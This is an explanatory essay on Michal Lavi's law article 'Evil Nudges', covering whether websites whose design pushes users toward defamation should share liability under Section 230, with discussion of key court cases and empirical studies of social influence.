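# Michal Lavi's "Evil Nudges" and platform liability for manipulative design

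## What the article is about and the ideas it starts from

*Evil Nudges* (2018), an American law journal article by the legal scholar Michal Lavi, is about websites whose design pushes users to defame other people. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Its victim can normally sue the person who wrote it, and Lavi argues that in some cases the victim should also be able to sue the company behind the website.

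Lavi's first example is TheDirty.com, a gossip site. Its name suggested what to post, and the button for sending in a story was labelled "submit dirt". The site's manager chose which submissions to publish and added his own nasty remarks. But the stories came from users, and US law generally holds only users responsible for such stories. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the site was immune. Lavi thinks this frees a party that helped to cause the harm from liability. In her view, a platform (a website or app that carries content made by its users; she says "online intermediary") should share liability when its design pushes people towards defamation, and the standard of liability should depend on how strong the push was.

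The article appeared in the fall 2018 issue of the Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law. The university's online repository dates the same issue 2020 and uses that year in its recommended citation. Lavi was a postdoctoral fellow at the law faculty of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem when the article appeared. She had published two articles on liability for online speech, one on the indirect liability of sites that host defamation and one on their direct liability. She presents this article as the third in the series.

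In "Evil Nudges," Lavi wants to compensate third parties harmed by platforms' nudges, such as the person a TheDirty.com post is about, rather than the users who are nudged. She writes a good deal about personal data and algorithms, but she treats them as tools that make a nudge stronger. Her closing pages leave several questions to future research, including when the law should regard a nudge as manipulation and whether platforms should be liable for nudges that work against the interests of the nudged users.

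### Nudges and evil nudges

The word "nudge" comes from a 2008 book of that name by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They start from choice architecture, the arrangement of the setting in which people choose, including the order of a menu, the wording of a label, and what happens if someone does nothing. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without banning an option or greatly changing people's incentives. In an article on misconceptions about nudging, Sunstein gives reminders, warnings, GPS devices and automatic enrolment as examples. A criminal penalty is not a nudge, because it gives people a strong incentive to avoid one of the options.

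Automatic enrolment is an example of a nudge. People tend to stay with the default, so an official can make the preferred outcome the default and expect most people to keep it, while anyone who objects can still opt out. Thaler and Sunstein named this approach libertarian paternalism because it steers people for their own good but leaves them free to choose otherwise.

Some libertarians reply that the phrase contradicts itself, since they see guiding a choice as little better than removing it. Sunstein (2014), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, answered that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, because someone has to put the menu in some order and even the weather influences people's choices. Lavi accepts that no design is neutral but doesn't think this excuses designers. Designers who cannot avoid influencing people may still intend to influence them in a particular direction, and she thinks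 that ignoring such intentions distorts the idea of responsibility.

Lavi defines an evil nudge as one that damages the welfare of the people nudged or of third parties instead of promoting it. She adds that illicit motives often lie behind these nudges and that the harm may be severe. Her definition depends on a nudge's effects and doesn't require a bad motive.

Under Sunstein's test for manipulation, which Lavi cites from *Do People Like Nudges?* (2016), a statement or action can be manipulative if it does not appeal sufficiently to people's capacity for reflective and deliberate choice. The wrong lies in how the influence works on the person, regardless of the outcome. Sunstein's 2015 summary of *The Ethics of Nudging* likewise separates two objections: many nudges are objectionable because their designers have illicit ends, and some because they manipulate. Lavi's evil nudges mostly fall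 under the objection about ends.

The two tests can give different verdicts on the same design. JuicyCampus, a defunct gossip site for students, openly used the slogan "Keep it juicy", and Lavi notes that people who receive this sort of encouragement usually know they are being nudged. The slogan is still an evil nudge if it leads users to post slander. Its openness does not guarantee that it passes Sunstein's test, since a message in plain view can still work on intuition, as graphic health warnings do. Conversely, a default that quietly enrols people in a beneficial scheme may bypass reflection and leave everyone better off. Some designs look bad on both tests. Lavi describes a review site where most of the categories were accusations such as "con artists". A customer with a mild complaint might pick a harsh category without noticing the menu's influence, and this would hurt the business.

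Thaler and Sunstein discussed evil nudges briefly, and their remedy was to make designers show what they are doing. Lavi thinks this transparency is too weak a remedy for two reasons. The first is that a visible nudge still changes behaviour, and telling people about it usually does not reduce the effect. The second seems to me the decisive one for defamation.

A notice on the page informs the user who is about to post, not the person harmed by the post, who may never have visited the site. Lavi sees some use in requiring platforms to disclose how they steer people, because a victim who knows about the steering has a better chance of proving it in court. But users often don't read or understand disclosures, so she treats this duty as a supplement to liability.

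### How a rumour spreads

The harm in defamation depends heavily on how far the statement travels. To explain how design affects that, Lavi borrows a model from sociology.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions with two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. Rioting gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Each person therefore has a threshold, the proportion of the group he would have to see join before the benefits of joining exceeded the costs for him. Some people have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

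Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one participant because nobody else will join a single rioter.

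The general rule is short. Let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops where *F(r) = r*. In the altered crowd, 1% have joined after the first step, and the share with a threshold of 1% or lower is also 1%, namely the window-breaker himself. So nothing more happens. Granovetter drew the lesson that it is hazardous to read people's dispositions off the result. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, though the two crowds are almost identical.

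He listed rumours among the model's applications. A person's threshold is the number of others they must hear a story from before they believe it enough to repeat it, and it varies from person to person. Lavi builds on this with three groups taken from Sunstein's work on rumours: receptives, who accept a new idea readily; neutrals, who need a little more convincing; and skeptics, who accept it only when many others seem to agree. If enough receptives hear a story early on, it can spread to the neutrals and finally the skeptics. Platform design can help the story spread. A site's name may attract people already inclined to believe the worst, and its menus and slogans may increase the number of hostile posts each visitor sees. Repetition also makes a claim more credible, so a victim who tries to correct it starts at a disadvantage.

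This extension is plausible, but it goes beyond the model's original purpose. Granovetter took preferences as given and said he was not explaining where they come from. Lavi's argument depends on design changing who is in the crowd and how ready they are to act. She supports that with other research, mainly on framing and social influence. When she sets out the model, she gives no measured thresholds for any real gossip site.

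The model's sensitivity also poses a problem for lawsuits. If one person's threshold can decide whether a story spreads, a small nudge might do great damage, but a victim would have trouble proving that the nudge caused it. Later work reduces this problem somewhat. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds, and so more predictable. For example, if someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally acts after seeing only one person act, the gap that stopped the second riot might not stop it.

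### Section 230 and the Roommates.com decision

Even a victim who could prove the effect of a nudge would still face an obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. Under it, a platform does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York case about Prodigy, an online service that received over 60,000 messages a day. Prodigy had deleted some messages from its boards for offensiveness and bad taste, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, responsible for a libel it had failed to delete. By that reasoning, a company was safer if it moderated nothing, and Congress wanted to remove the penalty for trying to moderate.

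A platform loses the protection for any content that it is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing. The statute does not define "development", and Lavi argues that many platforms arguably develop content through their nudges. The decision most useful to her argument is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

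Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Users had to fill in a profile before they could search or post. The form asked for their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would be living in the household, and then for their preferences about a roommate on the same points. Users picked many of the answers from drop-down menus, and the form ended with an empty box for "Additional Comments". The site used the answers to filter search results and to decide which listings to email to whom, so it would not show or email a gay man listings from people who accepted only straight men. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that the site's practices broke housing discrimination laws.

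The Ninth Circuit considered each part of the site separately. The questions were the company's own words, so Section 230 did not cover them. The profiles were harder because users had supplied the answers, but the majority held that the company had become a co-developer of that information by requiring it as a condition of entry and offering a limited set of ready-made answers. The company also lost protection for its search and email systems, because they used those same answers to steer people away from housing. It kept its immunity for the comment box, where it had asked users for a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted, without suggesting anything discriminatory, and had published their responses unchanged.

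This led to the material contribution test, under which a platform helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what is allegedly unlawful about it. In the court's examples, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message keeps his immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting loses it, because he has made the message libellous. An ordinary search engine is a neutral tool even when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate". A dating site with compulsory menus for sex, race and religion is also a neutral tool, as long as the menus contribute nothing to the alleged illegality.

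That last illustration limits how much the case supports Lavi's argument. A site with compulsory menus lost its protection only if the menus were connected to what made the content illegal. In housing the connection was close, because asking certain questions can itself break the law. Asking for gossip is not unlawful in the same way, and some of the gossip may be true. The majority also said that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, so that websites would not have to fight repeated claims that they had tacitly encouraged someone's wrongdoing. Yet it told operators that they would be safe if they did not "encourage illegal content" or require users to enter it, and the word "encourage" left room for suits against sites like TheDirty.com.

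An earlier opinion in the same case, *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), came closer to Lavi's subject. In it, the Ninth Circuit imagined a site called harrassthem.com, with the slogan "Don't Get Mad, Get Even", whose operator invited visitors to supply damaging information about a victim and told them that rumours were acceptable. The judges thought such an operator "might well" be responsible for the result. Lavi uses the example more than once, but it has little force as precedent, because it was hypothetical and a larger panel's 2008 ruling superseded the opinion.

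Three of the eleven judges in 2008 dissented in part. They thought that drop-down menus and search functions were basic features of interactive websites, and that the majority had left operators without a clear line between safety and liability. Lavi wants more liability than they did, but agrees that the line is unclear. She asks what a neutral tool is, what counts as a material contribution, and whether adding more options to the menus would have changed the result.

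The 2008 ruling decided only whether Section 230 shielded the company. The trial court then found that the company had broken the housing laws, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2012). The federal Fair Housing Act applies to the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which the judges read as an independent living unit, and they doubted that Congress had meant to regulate whom people live with inside one. A woman, for example, may want only women as roommates for privacy or safety. Since choosing a roommate on such grounds was lawful, so was helping people to do it. Lavi suggests that the reason for denying immunity may therefore no longer hold. That is probably right on these facts, but the 2008 test refers to alleged illegality, and the later panel did not withdraw that test.

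## Lavi's three kinds of nudge and the liability she attaches to each

No website design is neutral, so a rule that made platforms liable for any influence on their users would apply to every platform. Lavi therefore narrows liability in two steps. She first sorts nudges by how they affect users, then bases the standard of liability for a particular nudge on how free it leaves users to take part without defaming anyone.

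### Focal points, channeling and encouragement

A focal point is a site's name or evident purpose, which affects who joins. Lavi takes the idea from sociologists who study how people form close ties around something they share, such as a workplace or a club. TheDirty.com's name tends to attract people who enjoy gossip and put off those who dislike it. This indirectly affects what visitors write. A like-minded crowd is also less likely to contradict a nasty story.

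Some focal points invite harmful content more directly than others. Lavi expects a site called JuicyCampus to carry more falsehoods than one called "Students", because asking for something juicy tempts people to distort even true stories. She accepts that the name also invites harmless gossip. Complaint sites such as BadBusiness.com attract unhappy customers and put off happy ones, but they also warn people about bad companies. Focal points are easy to see, and Lavi gives personal data no special role in them, since every visitor sees the same name.

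Channeling and leading happens after a user has joined, through menus, tags, default settings, filters and search tools. Users need these tools because there is too much to read, but a platform can use them to bias what people write. If most options on a scale are harsh, the middle one will be too, and people adjust their judgement from there. If a review site hides positive reviews by default, most visitors will leave the setting alone.

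Users seldom notice any of this, which makes channeling the hardest kind of nudge to detect. Personal data make channeling more precise, because a platform can narrow a menu according to the user's earlier answers or use machine learning to choose which options to show each person.

Encouragement is a direct appeal, usually a slogan or a button. IsAnyoneUp.com, a site for publishing nude photos of people without their consent, used the slogan "Pure Evil". Jerk.com copied profiles from Facebook and invited visitors to label the people in them "Jerk" or "not a Jerk". Users can easily see these appeals, and many find slogans and banners a nuisance.

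Lavi thinks targeted appeals are more effective. A platform can analyse its network to find its most influential users, send them a link to a defamatory post and ask them to share it. Their friends then see an endorsement from someone they know. The victim can't see the private message that prompted the sharing.

Some of her evidence for this influence comes from two Facebook experiments. In one, researchers checked voting records and found that users who had seen posts about their friends voting were more likely to vote. In the other, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts, and those users then wrote more negative words. Both suggest that a platform can change what people do by changing what it shows them. But neither experiment measured defamation or tested a site's name or menu, so they provide little evidence of how much defamation a given design causes.

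### Two standards borrowed from copyright law

Lavi adapts two of copyright law's rules for companies that help others infringe. Inducement liability applies when a platform intentionally encourages a wrong, even if it does not know of each instance. Contributory liability, in her scheme, applies when a platform knows of a specific defamatory post and does not remove it.

Lavi models inducement on *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case. Film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software. The plaintiffs' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. But the lower courts cleared the two firms, partly because files passed directly between users' computers and the firms could not tell who was copying what.

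The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The Court had a lot of evidence of that aim. StreamCast had tried to attract users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had already sued, and its chief technology officer had declared that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Grokster's name was apparently derived from Napster's. Both firms sold advertising that became more valuable as use grew, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted files.

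Lavi would apply inducement liability to strong nudges, which leave users little choice but to defame someone or stay off the site. A court would presume that the platform intended the defamation. The platform would share liability with the user for every defamatory post on the site, including posts it had never seen and posts it had removed. She wants the liability to deter companies from ever building such sites. She would treat personalised recommendations of illegal content the same way, because the platform chooses what each user sees. A federal court had taken a different view in 2017, when it called a site's recommendations neutral tools. Lavi argues that a company need not know about each recommendation to be liable, because it has general knowledge of the strong nudges its algorithms create and can avoid using them.

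The presumption of intent goes well beyond *Grokster*. According to the headnotes in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009), knowing of infringement or giving customers ordinary technical support does not by itself make a distributor liable. The plaintiffs in *Grokster* had internal emails and draft advertisements as evidence of intent, while a victim of TheDirty.com could rely on the site's name and its "submit dirt" button.

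Lavi acknowledges that some copyright courts have refused to infer intent from a platform's name, but argues that a name should be enough in defamation cases because of how much it can worsen the harm. Greater harm is a reason to hold operators to a stricter standard, but it is weak evidence of what a particular operator intended. Lavi does not explain how a platform could rebut the presumption.

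A weak nudge leaves users a real alternative to defamation, so it creates no presumption. The platform is liable only if it actually knows of a specific defamatory post and leaves it up. Lavi rejects looser tests, such as whether the platform ignored warning signs, because they caused confusion in a long copyright dispute between Viacom and YouTube.

Her examples fall into six groups:

| Kind of nudge | Strong: inducement liability | Weak: contributory liability |
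|---|---|---|
| Focal point | TheDirty.com | BadBusiness.com |
| Channeling and leading | A menu with only unlawful options, as at Roommates.com | An unbalanced menu with some neutral options, as at Ripoff Report |
| Encouragement | "Submit dirt"; "Pure Evil" | "Keep it juicy"; "Don't let them get away with it" |

Lavi's examples of strong channeling are the least convincing. The menus at Roommates.com offered answers that were alleged to be discriminatory, not defamatory. Lavi also imagines a hotel review site that offers only two titles, "reasonable hotel" and "awful hotel", and describes both as unlawful. But "reasonable hotel" harms nobody, and "awful hotel" is an opinion. A menu with only defamatory options would fit her definition, but such menus are probably rare.

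The copyright law on which Lavi modeled her lighter standard has weakened since she wrote. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet access provider whose customers had shared copyrighted files. The legal scholar Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the seven-justice majority seemingly rejected the rule that a company is liable if it knows of an infringement and contributes materially to it. A company is now contributorily liable for copyright infringement only if it induces the infringement or sells a service tailored to it. AIPLA, an intellectual property lawyers' association, gives the same account in *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), and adds that Justice Sotomayor, who wrote separately,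 would have kept liability for material contribution.

Both surviving grounds resemble Lavi's strong nudges. Her rule for weak nudges can no longer rest on the copyright analogy and needs its own justification. *Cox* leaves room for one because it was a copyright case and did not decide what defamation law should require.

Section 230 could still bar any such suit. Lavi thinks courts could allow it without new legislation by reading Roommates.com broadly.

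### Why she wants two standards

Lavi defends the scheme on grounds of fairness and efficiency. Her fairness argument uses corrective justice, the idea, going back to Aristotle, that someone who wrongfully harms another person should compensate them for the loss. Most theorists think this requires some fault as well as harm. She draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued that the wrong lies in exposing other people to a much greater risk than they create in return. A site that pushes its users to defame strangers does this, because the strangers pose no comparable risk to the site. A weak nudge is closer to the ordinary risks of life online, so she thinks it would be unfair to hold the platform liable for the nudge alone.

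Lavi says that a platform's knowledge of a specific post shows both fault and a causal link between the nudge and the defamation. The claim about fault is reasonable, since a platform that knowingly leaves a libel online is partly to blame for the harm that follows. But knowledge doesn't establish causation. If a platform learns of a post a week after it appeared, that is no evidence that a slogan led the user to write it. The lighter standard makes more sense as liability for failing to remove a post. The weak nudge would then be the reason to place this duty on some platforms and not on mere hosts.

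The efficiency argument depends on who can prevent the harm most cheaply. The author of a post may be anonymous or have no money. The platform controls its own design and can usually spread the cost of a judgment across its users, which a victim cannot do. But liability might also discourage honest complaints, forums where minorities discuss unpopular ideas, useful menus and filters, and small non-commercial sites that cannot afford a lawsuit. Lavi gives no figures for the benefits or harms of liability. She concludes that the case for liability is stronger for stronger nudges, because they do more harm and are easy for platforms to avoid. Weak nudges often have legitimate uses, so she would rather have platforms remove particular posts than abandon the design.

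She therefore rejects a single rule for all platforms. Complete immunity would give the worst sites no reason to change. If inducement were the only ground for liability, gossip and complaint sites could ignore libels they knew about. If contributory liability were the only ground, TheDirty.com could carry on as before, removing posts one at a time after each had already caused harm.

Another option is negligence, under which a court would ask whether the platform had taken reasonable care and could weigh the design, the harm and the available precautions together. In 2018, before she turned to negligent design, Lavi thought this standard too open-ended and worried about hindsight. People who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to judge the conduct as more careless than they otherwise would. She argued that courts could identify a strong nudge, or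 a platform's actual knowledge of a post, more reliably than unreasonable conduct.

Lavi is probably right about actual knowledge, which an email to the platform might prove. Her argument is weaker for strong nudges. Whether a design left users a real choice is a question of degree, and the judge or jury answering it will already know that someone defamed the plaintiff, so some of the hindsight problem would remain.

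### Ripoff Report under her rules

Lavi discusses features of Ripoff Report, a consumer complaint site, in different parts of the article. The site's name is a focal point for negative reviews, and its review categories were mostly accusations. Its slogan was "Don't let them get away with it! Let the truth be known!" The site also ran a paid programme for businesses named in complaints.

In her table, Lavi puts the unbalanced menu and the slogan under contributory liability. The name "Ripoff Report" belongs there too, by analogy with BadBusiness.com. Someone who read only the table would conclude that Ripoff Report faces the lighter standard.

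Lavi adds that if a platform combines several kinds of nudge in a way that makes the harm worse, a court should treat the combination as a strong nudge, even if each part leaves users a choice. Ripoff Report uses all three kinds, so this rule points to inducement. If a platform nudges users to defame people and charges to remove the posts, that also indicates intent.

The rule on fees probably does too, though less clearly. Lavi says the programme purported to investigate and resolve complaints for large fees, which is not quite the same as selling removal, but she cites Ripoff Report in her footnote to the rule.

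Suppose a customer falsely posts on a site that a roofer takes deposits and disappears. Under contributory liability, the site would owe nothing if it removed the post once the roofer had reported it and proved the claim false. Under inducement liability, the site would share responsibility with the customer from the moment the post appeared, even if it later removed the post.

JuicyCampus would also move from weak to strong, because it combined a suggestive name with the slogan "Keep it juicy". So might many other complaint and gossip sites, since most have a name, some categories and a slogan. If any combination of weak nudges counts as strong, few sites will stay under the lighter standard, including the complaint sites that Lavi values for warning consumers. A court could avoid this by asking whether the combination left users little choice. That test would be closer to her definition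 of a strong nudge, but she does not say how a court should measure a cumulative effect.

### Nudges that victims cannot see

The roofer can see Ripoff Report's name and slogan, but not a private message urging an influential user to share the complaint or a menu the site shows only to certain people. Victims will rarely sue over nudges they don't know about, so platforms would have an incentive to use hidden ones.

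Lavi suggests several ways to expose hidden nudges. A user who finds a platform's message annoying might make it public, and fear of this might deter some companies. Regulators could ask or pay independent researchers to look for biased algorithms and manipulative practices. The duty of disclosure that she proposes as a supplement to liability would also help. She expects these measures to expose only some of the nudges.

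Her preferred remedy is to raise the damages when a hidden nudge does come to light, an idea she takes from work on tax evasion. If *H* is the harm in each case and *p* is the chance that the platform has to pay for it, the award that makes the platform bear the full expected cost is

*D = H / p*

Suppose a hidden nudge causes $100,000 of harm each time it is used, and one case in four leads to a judgment. With ordinary damages, the platform pays an average of $25,000 each time and may decide that the nudge is worth it. An award of $400,000 per judgment raises the average to $100,000 and restores the deterrent.

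The calculation is simple, but a court would struggle to find *p*, because nobody knows how many hidden nudges went undetected. If *p* in the example were really one in ten, the right award would be $1 million. Independent research would raise the chance of detection and give courts some basis for estimating it.

Although multiplied damages may deter the platform, they also fail to achieve Lavi's other aim, corrective justice, which requires repairing the harm to each person. The platform pays the right total, but one victim receives $400,000 for a loss of $100,000 and the other three receive nothing.

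She thinks punitive damages would also be justified when a platform uses hidden means to induce defamation, because such damages are meant to punish as well as deter. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could also investigate and seek penalties for unfair or deceptive practices. This has some precedent, since her Jerk.com example comes from a court case between the Commission and the man behind the site. An agency can act without waiting for a victim to discover the nudge, but a penalty paid to the government would not compensate the people the site's users had defamed.

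## Opposing views of platform liability and what courts have decided

Lavi's two standards would help victims only if courts let their suits proceed despite Section 230. US courts have usually refused, and many lawyers and scholars think they were right.

### Broad immunity and reasonable care

The leading decision for broad immunity involved TheDirty.com. Sarah Jones, a high school teacher, sued the site and its manager, Nik Richie, over posts that users had written about her. Richie had added remarks of his own, including a crude comment about teachers' sex lives. A jury awarded Jones $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, according to Justia's *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014). In *Sarah Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment, et al* (2014), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, vacated the judgment and told the trial court to rule for Richie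 and his company.

The trial court had denied immunity because Richie encouraged defamatory posts and, by commenting on them, adopted them as his own. The Sixth Circuit rejected both reasons. It thought that a test based on encouragement would stretch "development" until little of the immunity was left. It also reasoned that Richie's comments could not have made the posts defamatory, because he added them after the posts were finished. In *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity* (2014), lawyers at the firm Proskauer called the trial court's ruling an outlier and said the appeal had broken no new ground.

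Courts have treated Ripoff Report similarly. Lavi describes a 2008 case in which a reviewer picked the heading "Con Artists" from the site's list. The judge found it obvious that a site with that name encouraged defamatory posts, but knew of no legal authority for holding its operator responsible for all of them. The reviewer had been free to pick a different heading.

On this view, people who choose their own words should answer for them. Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, wrote that "justice is not served when the wrong entities are held liable" in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, a blog post about a suit over a child's death.

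The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes would let a platform keep its immunity only if it could show that it responded reasonably to unlawful uses of its service. They would like courts to read Section 230 this way, and Congress to amend it if courts decline. They also offer a more modest proposal, which would remove immunity only from a site whose operator encourages destructive abuse or knows that people mainly use the site for it.

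Citron and Wittes focus on how a platform responds to abuse, while Lavi focuses on how strongly its design encourages it. The operator of a gossip site that solicits damaging stories but quickly deletes any libel it learns about could argue that this response was reasonable. Under Lavi's inducement standard, the operator would still share liability for the deleted posts.

The economic case for more liability has grown stronger since 2018. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that lawmakers and judges protected platforms on the weak assumptions that liability would inevitably discourage innovation and that market pressure would make platforms police their users anyway. But platforms make money from engagement, including what bad actors generate. Like Lavi, Spier and Van Loo note that many wrongdoers cannot pay damages, and add that automated monitoring has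 made it more feasible for platforms to prevent harm.

One of the economic models they cite suggests that a platform has no financial incentive to avoid harming people outside its network. This is especially relevant to defamation, because a customer who has a bad experience may leave, but the subject of a gossip post may never have been a customer. The model supports Lavi's concern for third parties. It doesn't show that courts should sort nudges into strong and weak ones, since the incentive problem exists even on a site that doesn't nudge anyone.

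### Does the design cause the speech?

Several courts have protected complaint sites partly because the sites did not force anyone to post anything illegal. Lavi agrees that users can ignore a nudge, and concedes that it is difficult to tell whether they would have posted without one. But she argues that platforms exploit predictable biases on a scale no individual can match, which makes defamation more likely and more damaging. She also thinks a strong nudge can be very difficult to resist.

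Some of her best evidence comes from an experiment that Lev Muchnik and colleagues published in 2013, run on a social news site where readers could vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly assigned about 101,000 new comments to receive one fake up-vote, one fake down-vote, or no fake vote. The fake up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect because other readers tended to correct them.

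A very small cue can start a cascade, as Lavi says. But users corrected the down-votes, which complicates her argument because it suggests that a crowd sometimes resists a push towards hostility.

In her footnote, Lavi also credits this experiment with showing that people prefer to download files that others have already downloaded. That result seems to belong to the next paper she cites there, by Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2006), which she lists without a description. They had more than 14,000 people choose songs in an artificial music market. When participants could see earlier download counts, popular songs became more popular and success became harder to predict. This doesn't affect her argument, since both experiments found social influence.

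Lavi also cites a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, who traced about 126,000 true and false stories shared by some 3 million people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The researchers attributed the difference to people rather than bots, which spread both kinds at the same rate. The study is good evidence that a libel can spread faster than its correction. But it compared stories without varying the site's design, so it is poor evidence about the effect of nudges. A defender of immunity could cite it to show that people spread falsehoods without being nudged.

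In a more recent experiment that did vary the design, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Some users saw more posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and others saw fewer. Reordering the feeds alone shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, a small but measurable effect.

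Neither these studies nor the Facebook experiments that Lavi cites tested defamation, so she has to infer that design also affects whether people write damaging falsehoods about someone. That inference is reasonable for a button labeled "submit dirt" but weaker for a slightly unbalanced menu.

In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim about Facebook's algorithm partly because of causation. The plaintiff's father, Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people whom the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook had fed Roof extremist material because such material holds users' attention. The judges held that she had not plausibly alleged a close enough causal connection under South Carolina law, so she would have lost even without Section 230. The victims Lavi describes would have a shorter causal chain to prove,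 from a platform's prompt to the post a user writes in response.

### Is a nudge the platform's own speech?

Section 230 protects platforms only from claims about other people's content, so it should not cover a nudge that is the platform's own speech. Lavi argues that platforms "cannot have it both ways" by claiming to be speakers when they want First Amendment protection for their speech and mere navigational tools when someone sues them. She regards slogans as plainly speech and site names as expressive, but she is less sure about menus and filters, which mainly help people find things.

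Her argument did badly in court at first. The 2017 ruling that treated recommendations as neutral tools came in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a suit over a man who died after buying heroin through a discussion group that a website had steered him to. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2019, reasoning that recommendations and notifications were not content in themselves. The same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed one of the few precedents in Lavi's favour, *Daniel v. Armslist*. A state appeals court had allowed a suit against a gun sales site whose search options allegedly helped people who could not legally own guns find private sellers. The supreme court held that Section 230 barred the suit.

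The position changed in 2024 with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a challenge to state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its editorial judgments. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to what users do online.

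Less than two months later, the Third Circuit applied this reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video, which urged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok's algorithm had put the video on her personalised "For You Page". Her mother alleged that the company knew the videos were spreading and recommended them to children anyway. The court held that if curating a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, so the statute's immunity did not bar claims based on the recommendation.

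This is close to Lavi's argument, but the ruling has limits. The Third Circuit relied on the fact that Nylah had not searched for the video, and said that TikTok might look more like a repository if she had. TikTok had also conceded that its algorithm, as described in the complaint, was like those in *Moody*. A victim of a gossip site could use the ruling if a platform recommended the libelous post to readers unprompted, but would have a harder time if they found it by searching for her name.

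The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in the Charleston case. It compared Facebook's algorithm to a newspaper editor who puts the stories most likely to sell papers on the front page. The court reasoned that arranging other people's material is part of publishing, so a claim about the arrangement is a claim against a publisher. The plaintiff called the algorithm a defective product, but she could not show that it was dangerous without objecting to the content it promoted. One judge dissented in part over Facebook's "groups you should join" feature, which she saw as Facebook's own message to users. The majority replied that the plaintiff had not alleged that such a suggestion led Roof to join a hate group, and left open whether Section 230 would cover these suggestions.

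The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). The refusal left the disagreement between the two appeals courts unresolved.

In July 2025, a New York appeals court found another problem with *Anderson* in a suit over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Goldman (2025), in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, quotes the majority's description of the law as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". Under this description, Section 230 protects the platform if its recommendations are other people's content, and the First Amendment protects it if they are its own speech.

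Some people who welcomed the result in *Anderson* disliked the court's reasoning. McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy advocacy group EPIC, agrees that Section 230 should not block claims that TikTok's own design caused the death, but criticises the court's reliance on the First Amendment (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024).

The New York court's dilemma is a serious problem for Lavi's argument, though it may not defeat it. The First Amendment does not protect all false and damaging statements, but "submit dirt" makes no false statement about anyone. Even if Lavi gets past Section 230 by showing that the invitation is the company's own speech, she must still defend a rule that makes a company liable for inviting a libel in words that are not themselves libellous.

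### Lawful complaints and legal certainty

Defenders of immunity worry that platforms facing lawsuits will delete truthful criticism as well as lies. Lavi agrees that even platforms neutral towards defamation may remove anything that attracts a complaint, because deleting a post is safer than investigating it. She also admits that her guidelines would provide less certainty than immunity does. Judges would have to assess how strong each nudge was, more suits would survive early motions to dismiss, and litigation would cost more.

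Lavi calls this relative ambiguity "a worthwhile price". One of her reasons is that a designer can avoid liability by changing the design, without screening every post. Another is that immunity can also reduce speech, because someone defamed in a mass attack online may stop speaking in public. She adds that immunity is less certain than it looks, citing an empirical study in which more than a third of claims survived a Section 230 defence. Precedents would make her rules clearer over time.

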